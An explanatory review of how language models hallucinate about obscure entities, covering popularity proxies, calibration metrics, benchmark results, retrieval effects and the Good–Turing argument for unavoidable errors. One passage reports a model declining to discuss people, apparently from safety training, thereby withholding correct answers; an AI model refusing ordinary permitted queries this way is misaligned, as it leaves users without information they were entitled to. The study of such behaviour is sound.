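# Model error rates on obscure cases and the oversight of rare high-stakes queries

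## What makes a case obscure, and what makes a query high-stakes?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses what it has learned to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them often, but tend to invent a private person's birthday, which the text may mention once or never. The invented answer usually reads as smoothly as a correct one. Such errors are hard to catch through oversight, in which people or other software check a model's output before release or in use, because a checker who can look at only a small sample will see few obscure cases. A mistake in one of them may still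 do real damage.

A few people, places and facts appear very often in web text, while most hardly appear at all. Researchers call the rarely mentioned ones the long tail and the frequently mentioned ones the head. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no single accepted definition of long-tail knowledge. They sorted what others had studied into rarity of language, culture, specialist field and period.

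### Rare where?

A case can be rare in the text a model learned from, in the questions people ask, or in the tests evaluators run. These kinds of rarity often occur together, but they don't have to.

Suppose a pharmacist in Tbilisi asks a chatbot, in Georgian, whether a patient on warfarin may take ibuprofen. People all over the world ask this question, and English medical writing covers it thoroughly, but far less medical text exists in Georgian for a model to train on. Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*. They gave 20 common dental scenarios to the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in English and Georgian, and compared the antibiotic advice with published guidelines. In English, 57 of 60 answers matched the guidelines in full, compared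 with 46 of 60 in Georgian. The models were always right about whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Their errors in Georgian were mostly recommendations of a broader antibiotic than the guidelines accept.

Changing the language of a query doesn't always make models much less accurate, though. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, 11 models scored 95.27% on yes-or-no health questions in English and 93.82% on the same questions in Chinese. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar results across ten languages, each of which makes up roughly 1% or more of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Knowledge learned in English apparently carries over to languages with enough text of their own, but these studies don't establish how much text is enough.

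A subject can also be written about often but rarely asked about. A Victorian politician may appear on thousands of pages of digitised newspapers and parliamentary debates, while hardly anyone today asks a chatbot about him. The developers of the OLMo models publish their complete training text, which makes it possible to count how often a subject appears in it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares these counts for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products with Wikipedia page views, a public stand-in for what people ask about. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists fall in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.755 overall, 0.408 among the most-mentioned entities and 0.101 among the least-mentioned. For the least-mentioned people it was 0.003.

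The sample contains only the two extremes, which inflates the overall figure, and any correlation is weaker within a narrow range. Still, among obscure people, page views are almost no guide to how obscure each person is to the model.

Rarity in tests is different again, because it depends on what the test's makers happened to include. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions from real users with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) generated from textbooks. Users often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered. Atmospheric science's share of the questions was about 63 percentage points larger in the benchmark than among users. A model could therefore do badly on topics people ask about every day with little effect on its score.

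Copying users' questions into a test set wouldn't settle the matter either. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a tension between mirroring what people really ask, including their messy phrasing, and having enough high-risk prompts for statistically meaningful results.

### Measuring how well known something is

Companies seldom publish their training text, so most researchers use a popularity proxy, a measurable stand-in for how well known an entity is, usually Wikipedia page views. Others count the links into an article, or the statements about its subject in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six such statistics into one score. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) classifies an entity as long-tail if it has too few Wikidata statements to reach the top fifth of its category and has a Wikipedia article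 in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. Under this scheme, London is a head entity and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is a long-tail one.

The proxies disagree because some measure what the public reads, others what writers mention, and others what volunteer editors have entered so far. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares three of them on the same entities. The number of recorded facts that point to an entity correlates at 0.413 with how often its name occurs in Wikipedia's text and at 0.260 with page views. Page views and occurrences in the text correlate at 0.335.

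Even a single proxy for obscurity, such as page views, can give different results in different languages. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, built RiDiC, a collection of rivers, natural disasters and car models, to test how accuracy varies with popularity. English and Chinese page views correlate at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but at 0.16 for disasters, perhaps because an earthquake or flood draws readers mainly where it struck. RiDiC's tail includes the 1977 Vrancea earthquake, although it killed more than 1,500 people, most of them in Bucharest, and few Romanians would call it obscure.

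RiDiC also shows how much of the tail goes unmeasured. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia article, and 17,783 remain after the removal of stubs, which are too short to fact-check against. Even the tail rivers in a benchmark of this kind are therefore among the world's better-documented rivers. Shared names also make popularity harder to measure. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a simple count of the phrase in a body of text gives each river the combined total for all of them.

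Facts about a famous subject can also be obscure. Few people who have heard of the Mexican general Santa Anna could give the years in which he was vice-president. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that the number of passages mentioning both the subject of a question and its answer predicts a model's success better than the subject's page views do. This count is probably the closest available measure of the rarity that matters inside the model, but it requires access to the training text. Without that access, page views are a tolerable substitute for broad comparisons. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.70, across 22 models, between page views and the probability a model assigns to an entity's name.

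### Stakes

A query's stakes are the harm that would follow from a wrong answer. Unlike obscurity, they depend on what someone will do with the answer. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The same question can also have different stakes for different people. A wrong answer about the depth of a small river matters little to someone writing a quiz, but it could injure someone about to dive in.

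Rarity and stakes therefore vary separately, and every combination occurs. The capital of France is common and harmless to get wrong. The maximum daily dose of paracetamol is just as common, and a wrong figure can destroy a liver. The production years of the Renault Avantime, one of RiDiC's tail cars, are obscure and matter to a few enthusiasts. Which anaesthetic is safe for a patient with acute porphyria, a rare metabolic disorder in which certain drugs can set off a dangerous attack, is both obscure and grave. Oversight has most to fear from that last combination, but a query doesn't land there merely by being rare. In the Georgian dental study the less familiar language brought more departures from the guidelines, yet none of the 60 answers in the main comparison met the researchers' list of dangerous errors. (With 60 answers, a true rate of up to about 6% remains possible.)

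### Ten answers about rivers

The remaining terms describe how often a model is right, how sure it sounds, and whether the two match. To define them, suppose a model gives the lengths of ten rivers, six famous and four obscure, and states a percentage chance that each answer is right.

| Rivers | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Famous | 60% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
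| Obscure | 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Obscure | 60% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three wrong lengths are hallucinations, plausible false statements that the model presents as fact. A reply of "I don't know" would have been an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, also counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses serious doubt or points out a flaw in the question.

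The percentages are the model's stated confidence. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is zero, since the average confidence is 70% and seven of the ten answers are right. Real models do worse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

Calibration is a stricter requirement because it applies at each level of confidence. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, eight in ten should be right. The river model also meets this requirement, getting four out of five answers right at 80% and three out of five at 60%.

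Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The ten rivers yield 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 3, so the AUROC is 13/21, or about 0.62. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A model that gave 70% confidence for all ten rivers would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

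The model's average confidence is 70% on both the famous rivers and the obscure ones, but it is right on all six of the famous rivers and only one of the four obscure ones. Across the whole table, the model looks perfectly calibrated because its underconfidence on the famous rivers cancels out its overconfidence on the obscure ones.

This happens outside toy examples. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a program that predicts whether a model's answers are correct. On computer-security questions where the program gave 70–80% confidence, it looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But where the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning, accuracy was 50.0% at nearly the same confidence, and on the remaining questions it was 90.6%.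 The known remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group on a list and so protects only the groups that somebody thought to include. Sorting the questions by topic would not have revealed the group in this case, because it depended on how the model reasoned.

A system that may decline to answer needs two more measures. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on that share. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should refuse to classify. Neither measure means much alone, since a model that refuses everything makes no mistakes but is useless, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. If the river model releases only its 80% answers, coverage is 50% and selective accuracy is 80%. If it declines the obscure rivers instead,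 coverage rises to 60% and selective accuracy to 100%. The example was constructed to give this result, but it shows why a reliable sign of obscurity would be useful in addition to stated confidence. When refused questions go to a human expert, neither measure is sufficient, and the output of the whole system, including the expert, is what counts, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026).

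The stakes of a query can be expressed as the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the question. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so the river model should give its five 80% answers and withhold the rest. The three answers about famous rivers earn 3 points, but the two about obscure rivers lose 2, because the model is right only 50% of the time there despite its 80% confidence. Even a threshold that suits the stakes therefore lets bad answers through where the model is overconfident.

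### What an average hides

Developers and leaderboards mostly report a single score for a whole test. Badhe and colleagues link this practice to what medical imaging researchers call hidden stratification, where a system gets an excellent overall score but consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer.

A model that is 98% accurate on the 95% of queries that are common and 70% accurate on the other 5% has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 96.6%. That figure doesn't show that the model fails on 30% of the rare queries, or that these queries produce 44% of all its errors. If a new version reached 99% on the common queries and dropped to 51% on the rare ones, the overall accuracy would still be 96.6%.

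## How much more often do models err about obscure entities?

An average error rate hides the difference between famous and obscure subjects, so researchers have to score them separately. Braslavski and colleagues did this with RiDiC, a collection of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They sorted each kind into three tiers by English Wikipedia page views in 2024, with each tier accounting for a third of the views for its kind. Page views for rivers are so concentrated that the head tier contains only 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with an English article. These include the Rio Grande and the Yangtze, while the Yare, in the east of England, is in the tail.

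The researchers had GPT-5 and two much smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, write about every entity. A program split each answer into single facts, usually 25 to 30 of them, and picked out the most relevant paragraphs of the entity's Wikipedia article. Another language model then judged whether any of those paragraphs supported the fact. The table gives the share of facts judged to be supported.

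| Subject | Model | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Rivers | Llama | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Disasters | Llama | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cars | Llama | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Llama's scores fall by roughly half from well-known (head) to obscure (tail) entities, and Qwen's are within five points of Llama's throughout. GPT-5 declines less, but its share of unsupported facts nearly doubles for rivers (from 26% to 50%), triples for disasters (12% to 37%) and rises by more than half for cars (23% to 37%).

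Answers about obscure subjects are almost as long as answers about well-known ones. GPT-5 wrote about 30 facts on a head river and 27 on a tail river, which works out to roughly 8 unsupported statements about the head river and 14 about the tail river. A reader who judged by length and detail would have little reason to trust the tail answer less.

Counting unsupported facts gives a 1 km error in a river's length the same weight as a 500 km error, so Braslavski and colleagues also compared the lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. On tail rivers, the average error was 17% of the river's length for GPT-5, 63% for Llama and 80% for Qwen. On head rivers, it was 10%, 7% and 3% respectively. The reference data may partly explain GPT-5's surprisingly poor result on these famous rivers, since Wikidata gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles and Wikipedia gave it as 156. GPT-5's answers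 contained a checkable length for 420 tail rivers, compared with 507 for Qwen's, so part of GPT-5's advantage may come from omitting lengths for the rivers it had least information about.

GPT-5's gap is smaller in Chinese, at 15 points for rivers, 6 for disasters and 5 for cars, because its scores on famous subjects are much lower in that language. These figures deserve less weight because the tiers still depend on English page views, which are a poor guide to which disasters Chinese readers look up. The checking is also harsher, and on a set of translated answers it rated 54% of the facts as supported, while human judges had accepted 62%.

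### Earlier measurements

The link between rarity and error was well established before RiDiC. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in several open models' training text that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, rose on trivia questions from 25% with about ten such documents to above 55% with about ten thousand.

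Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare things are not simply harder. People who were given the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on well-documented questions and about as badly on rare ones, few of which the first had answered correctly. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model had less training overall, which may explain some of the drop.

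Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found much the same pattern using Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they made from Wikidata entries. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right, while GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) got 15% and 16%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

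The effect of popularity also depended on the kind of fact. Popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about which country something is in, perhaps because a model can often guess the country from the name. It made much more difference on questions about who directed a film.

The two groups disagreed about how much larger models would help. Mallen and colleagues thought that no practical increase in size would give models reliable knowledge of very obscure entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did steadily better on rare questions, but improved so slowly that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, over five million times as many as it had.

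For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,000 questions about films, books, academics and general subjects, with tiers defined much as in RiDiC. They let models answer "unsure" so that they could distinguish missing knowledge from wrong answers. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of questions correctly for head entities and 19.0% for tail entities. For films, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 10.9%, and more than 99.9% of the film titles in their data were in the tail.

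Models have since become much more accurate on obscure subjects, but the gap remains. In RiDiC, GPT-5 scored 0.63 on tail cars, higher than Llama or Qwen scored on head cars. That improvement required far less than a five-million-fold increase in size, so extrapolating from BLOOM is a poor guide to what later training methods can do. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a benchmark paper on little-documented subjects with conflicting accounts, reports that larger models and more reasoning improve recall but still leave it incomplete.

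Models also make errors about obscure entities when a question requires commonsense reasoning. Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) created 3,300 queries by replacing the popular entities in existing commonsense questions with obscure ones. One such question might be whether a certain composer could have owned a telephone, which depends on knowing roughly when the composer lived. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, still made frequent errors on these queries.

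### Models that answer less

A model can give fewer wrong answers about obscure entities if it declines more questions about them. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 23.3% of questions about head entities but only 15.9% of questions about tail entities, because it declined far more of the tail questions. The last column of the table leaves out the questions a model declined.

| Model and tier | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
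|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 answered questions about obscure entities less often, and a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. Llama 2 declined at nearly the same rate in both tiers, and its wrong answers increased for obscure entities both as a share of all questions and as a share of answers given. The first measure is the right one for a developer who wants to know how many false statements reach users, and the second for someone who has just received an answer about an obscure book.

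The BeQu benchmark in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) gives models even more freedom by having them list everything they know about an entity as short statements. Precision is the share of those statements that a set of reference documents supports, and recall is the share of the facts in the documents that the model produces. One experiment divided 600 entities into three tiers by the number of Wikidata statements about them.

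GPT-5.4's precision was slightly higher for less popular entities, falling from 69% in the least popular tier to 64% in the middle tier and 62% in the most popular. Its recall was 34% in the lower two tiers and 47% in the top one. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the more familiar pattern, with precision rising from 37% in the least popular tier to 48% in the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's precision barely changed, and its recall was around 9% in every tier.

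The instructions explain much of the difference from RiDiC. They told the model to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and perhaps 5 or 10 for a less popular one, and to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. A model that follows them can stop after the few facts it knows about a minor composer, but needs to include small details to list 50 facts about Mozart. In RiDiC, answers were about equally long for popular and less popular subjects. When a user wants one particular fact, such as the safe load of an obscure crane, the model can't substitute an easier one and has to either answer or decline.

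GPT-5.4's fall in precision is also uncertain. Each figure comes from 500 statements, so the 7-point difference between the top and bottom tiers has a margin of about 6 points either way, even if we treat every statement as independent. The bottom tier isn't very obscure, either. It contains 62% of the benchmark's main collection, from which Giordano and Razniewski excluded any entity with a Wikipedia article under 2,000 characters or fewer than ten Wikidata statements.

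A model may decline to answer even when it could answer correctly. When the researchers compared kinds of entity, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people and at most 16 of 100 in any other category. They suspect that safety training made the model less likely to discuss people. Such caution prevents some errors but also some correct answers.

How much models volunteer has varied considerably between releases. Giordano and Razniewski ran nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 200 entities. A combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.19 to 0.51 over the series, but it dipped at GPT-5 and again at GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, 86%, so it would look like the most knowledgeable of the nine on that measure alone, but it recalled only 17% of the facts in the reference documents.

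### What distorts the measured gap

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose better-known novel of the same title came out in 2001. The publication year makes that answer wrong. Many benchmark questions contain no such clue, and a model that picks the more famous namesake is then marked wrong for a reasonable reading of the question.

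Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found that 8% to 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar benchmarks refer to entities whose names aren't unique. Adding details to identify the right entity improved accuracy by up to 24.7%. Ambiguity affects questions about well-known entities less, because the most famous bearer of a name is usually the one meant, so these benchmarks overstate how much less models know about obscure entities.

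Many of these are still real mistakes for users. Someone who asks about the lesser-known of two doctors with the same name, without mentioning the other, may get facts about the wrong one. A careful reply would point out that there are two. *DeepAmbigQA* (2025) contains 1,800 questions in which a name has several possible meanings and the full answer has to cover them all. GPT-5 matched the complete answer on 13% of them, compared with 21% of unambiguous questions with long lists of answers.

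Short reference pages also tend to exaggerate the gap. If a river's article is a few paragraphs long, a model can state something true that the article omits, and the checker will mark it as unsupported. In one RiDiC answer, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength. The checker found no support for this in the storm's article or in pages from a Wikipedia search, but found support in other articles that link to the storm's page.

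Braslavski and colleagues tested the effect by adding the search results to the evidence. GPT-5's score on tail rivers rose from 0.50 to 0.53, as expected if the original pages contained too little information. Its score on head rivers fell from 0.74 to 0.66, even though extra pages can't make true statements false. The checker uses only the five paragraphs that rank as most relevant, so less useful paragraphs from the new pages probably displaced better ones.

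With the entity's own article alone, GPT-5's gap between head and tail was 24 points for rivers, 25 for disasters and 14 for cars. Taking the higher of the two scores for each tier narrows the rivers gap to 21 points and leaves the other two unchanged. This suggests that thin articles explain little of the gap, although we can't tell from Wikipedia pages how many true facts are missing from Wikipedia altogether.

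BeQu uses up to 20 web pages per entity as well as the Wikipedia article, but its references are still far from complete. In a check on 100 entities, 20 pages contained about 41% of the information found in 200 pages. Across the 20 models in the main experiment, the reference text contradicted only 7% of the statements and left another 44% undecided. Some of the undecided statements must be true, so a statement can be unsupported without being false. Measuring how much this inflates the gap would require people to check a sample from each tier by hand.

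Excluding short articles has the opposite effect. RiDiC leaves out stubs and pages under 200 characters, and Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question for which they found no relevant document, since their matching program had probably made a mistake. These choices are sensible, but they remove the subjects a model is least likely to know, which makes the measured gap too small. For GPT-5, a gap of 14 to 25 points is probably a little too large for obscure subjects with decent articles and too small for obscure subjects as a whole.

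### Does web search close the gap?

A model that can look facts up doesn't need to remember them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy on rare questions went from lower than on common ones to somewhat higher. Xion and colleagues also report high accuracy when the model receives the right passages.

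Outside experiments, the system has to find the passage first. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top Wikipedia paragraph from a search program. The paragraph corrected a wrong answer on 17% of PopQA questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. It contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of those where it did harm. The gains were largest on obscure subjects, and on popular ones the model often did as well or better from memory. The researchers therefore made the system search only when a subject's page views were below a threshold. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike.

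*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer with the help of search, shows how search affects the gap. Its truthfulness score penalises wrong answers more than missing ones. Without search, GPT-4 Turbo scored 21% on head entities, 11% on middle ones and 8% on tail ones. A simple search system raised the middle score by 7 points and the tail score by 6 but lowered the head score by 4. The gap between head and tail shrank from 13 points to 3, but 4 points of that reduction came from worse answers about famous entities.

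Search programs are also biased towards the famous. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) describes a test that uses people and things with the same name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the musician. Although each query contained enough detail to identify the right one, the search programs were twice as likely to return the wrong documents when the query concerned the less popular namesake. Xion and colleagues found that fetching more passages didn't help, apparently because the extra ones added noise.

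Current systems have far better search than those of 2022 and have little room to improve on short questions with one fixed answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, note that GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of such questions in which about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. They built a harder test, HalluHard, from 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

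A claim in law, medicine or research counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, a whole reply counts if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist. These were the rates for the two systems that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
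| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped greatly in medicine and research, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law, and Claude did slightly worse with it in programming. Both models date from around the start of 2026. Newer systems might do better here, since OpenAI's later releases score higher on BeQu, but BeQu tests a model's knowledge without search.

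Search helped mainly by reducing invented sources. On research questions, Claude's rate of bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Search was less effective at preventing the models from citing real sources that didn't support their claims. With search on, about 23% of Claude's research claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's still failed for this reason alone (the totals in the table minus the bad references). Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model might find the right paper and still have to guess at its details. These errors are hard to catch in review because a checker who only confirms that the paper exists will miss them.

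A true statement with the wrong source counts as an error, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The automatic judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. HalluHard also doesn't directly measure the gap between famous and obscure subjects. Half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the rates in the table combine them. The rates show that models make many errors on difficult professional questions even with search, but not how many of those errors are due to obscurity.

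Fan and colleagues tested obscurity separately with 350 short questions. Some were about papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries, and others were about papers and artworks that the researchers had made up. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give false answers about the real but obscure ones. GPT-5.2 declined more often with its thinking mode on, especially when the item was real.

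However, models sometimes produce "facts" about entities that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 invented entities, such as the International Airport of Andorra and a Dresden underground railway. GPT-5.4 produced "facts" about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A model that produced none about any of the 100 might still make things up about a real painter whose work has hung in one local gallery, so tests with invented names can't replace tests with obscure ones.

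## Why do models err on facts they have rarely seen?

A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never read that, but it can't use a rule to work out the birthday of a little-known painter. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary because someone who hasn't come across one can't infer it from anything else. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why.

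Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The preprint, which became their 2026 paper in *Nature*, attributes such answers to two stages of training. Learning to predict text leads a model to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions, and later training doesn't fix this because most tests reward guessing.

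### Estimating what a text leaves out

The first stage of the argument needs an estimate of how much the training text is missing. Alan Turing found a way to get one from the text itself, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a small collection of writing states someone's birthday 20 times:

| Whose birthday | Statements |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 |
| Marie Curie | 5 |
| Charles Darwin | 3 |
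| A local mayor | 2 |
| Four private people | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of statements. Here it is 4/20, or 20%. It estimates the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the collection yet.

This works because a statement removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive. If it gives Einstein's birthday, five other statements of that birthday remain. The birthday is missing from the rest of the collection only if the removed statement was one of the four that appear once, and the chance of picking one of those is 4 in 20.

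Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to questions and answers. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. In the table, four of the eight people appear only once, but the rate is 20% because the denominator is the number of statements, not people.

Twenty statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million, the estimate has at least a 99% chance of being within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues adapt from earlier work. The guarantee requires the statements to be drawn independently from the same source, which is only roughly true of web pages.

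### From missing facts to wrong answers

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict a huge body of text. If one in five birthday statements in the source of that text is about a person missing from the training data, a good predictor has to assign such statements about a fifth of its probability for birthday statements. When it generates text, it will produce them at about that rate, and it has to put a date in each. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. It could write that it doesn't know the date, but Kalai and Vempala note that people seldom start a sentence about a fact and then write that they have no idea, so a good predictor seldom will either.

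Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about arbitrary facts. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the number of wrong answers available for each question (the smallest such number, if it varies), N is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate at an easier task, sorting an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. In this task, the model accepts a statement if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the date has no influence on training, so it can be treated as if it were drawn at random afterwards. No method can sort true from false statements about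 such birthdays better than chance. When 20% of the statements concern missing birthdays, the sorting error is therefore at least about 10%, and the error rate for written answers is at least about 20%.

δ compares the model's answers with the source text at a single level of probability. For birthdays, consider every answer to which the model gives more than a 1-in-364 chance. δ is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often the source does. Pretraining tends to shrink it, because a model that produced them too rarely would predict text better if it raised all their probabilities together.

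In the preprint's main example, 20% of birthday facts appear once, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That is a rounded figure. The term for wrong answers takes off 2/364, or about 0.5 points, and the term for sample size can take off much more. If we assume perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees the following:

| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Guaranteed error rate |
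|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

The guarantee is uninformative with fewer than about 300,000 examples. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer and 2/E therefore equals 2. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

Calibration doesn't force a model to do much worse than this. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training data and picks a date at random for everyone else. With a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, with slight variation from sampling.

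### Never seen and rarely seen

The memorising model would get every birthday in the earlier table right, including the four that appear only once. It would make errors only about people who aren't in the table. Facts that appear once help indicate how much is missing, but the theorem gives no reason for a model to get those facts wrong.

Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically inevitable. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs and in several indexes, so a model has probably encountered its title more than once during training. They suggest that a model may instead invent references because it lacks the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

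Real models have trouble even with facts that appear several times in their training text. The theorem can explain errors about people who never appear in that text, but not the gradual rise in accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found in BLOOM as the number of relevant documents grew from ten to ten thousand. That rise probably has more to do with how neural networks store facts, which the theorem leaves out so that it applies to any kind of model.

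The theorem also gives a single error rate for a whole class of questions, not one for each entity. An overall rate of 20% is compatible with perfect answers about Einstein and almost certain error about a private person. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. Kalai and colleagues assume that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training data, and that the data contains no mistakes. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

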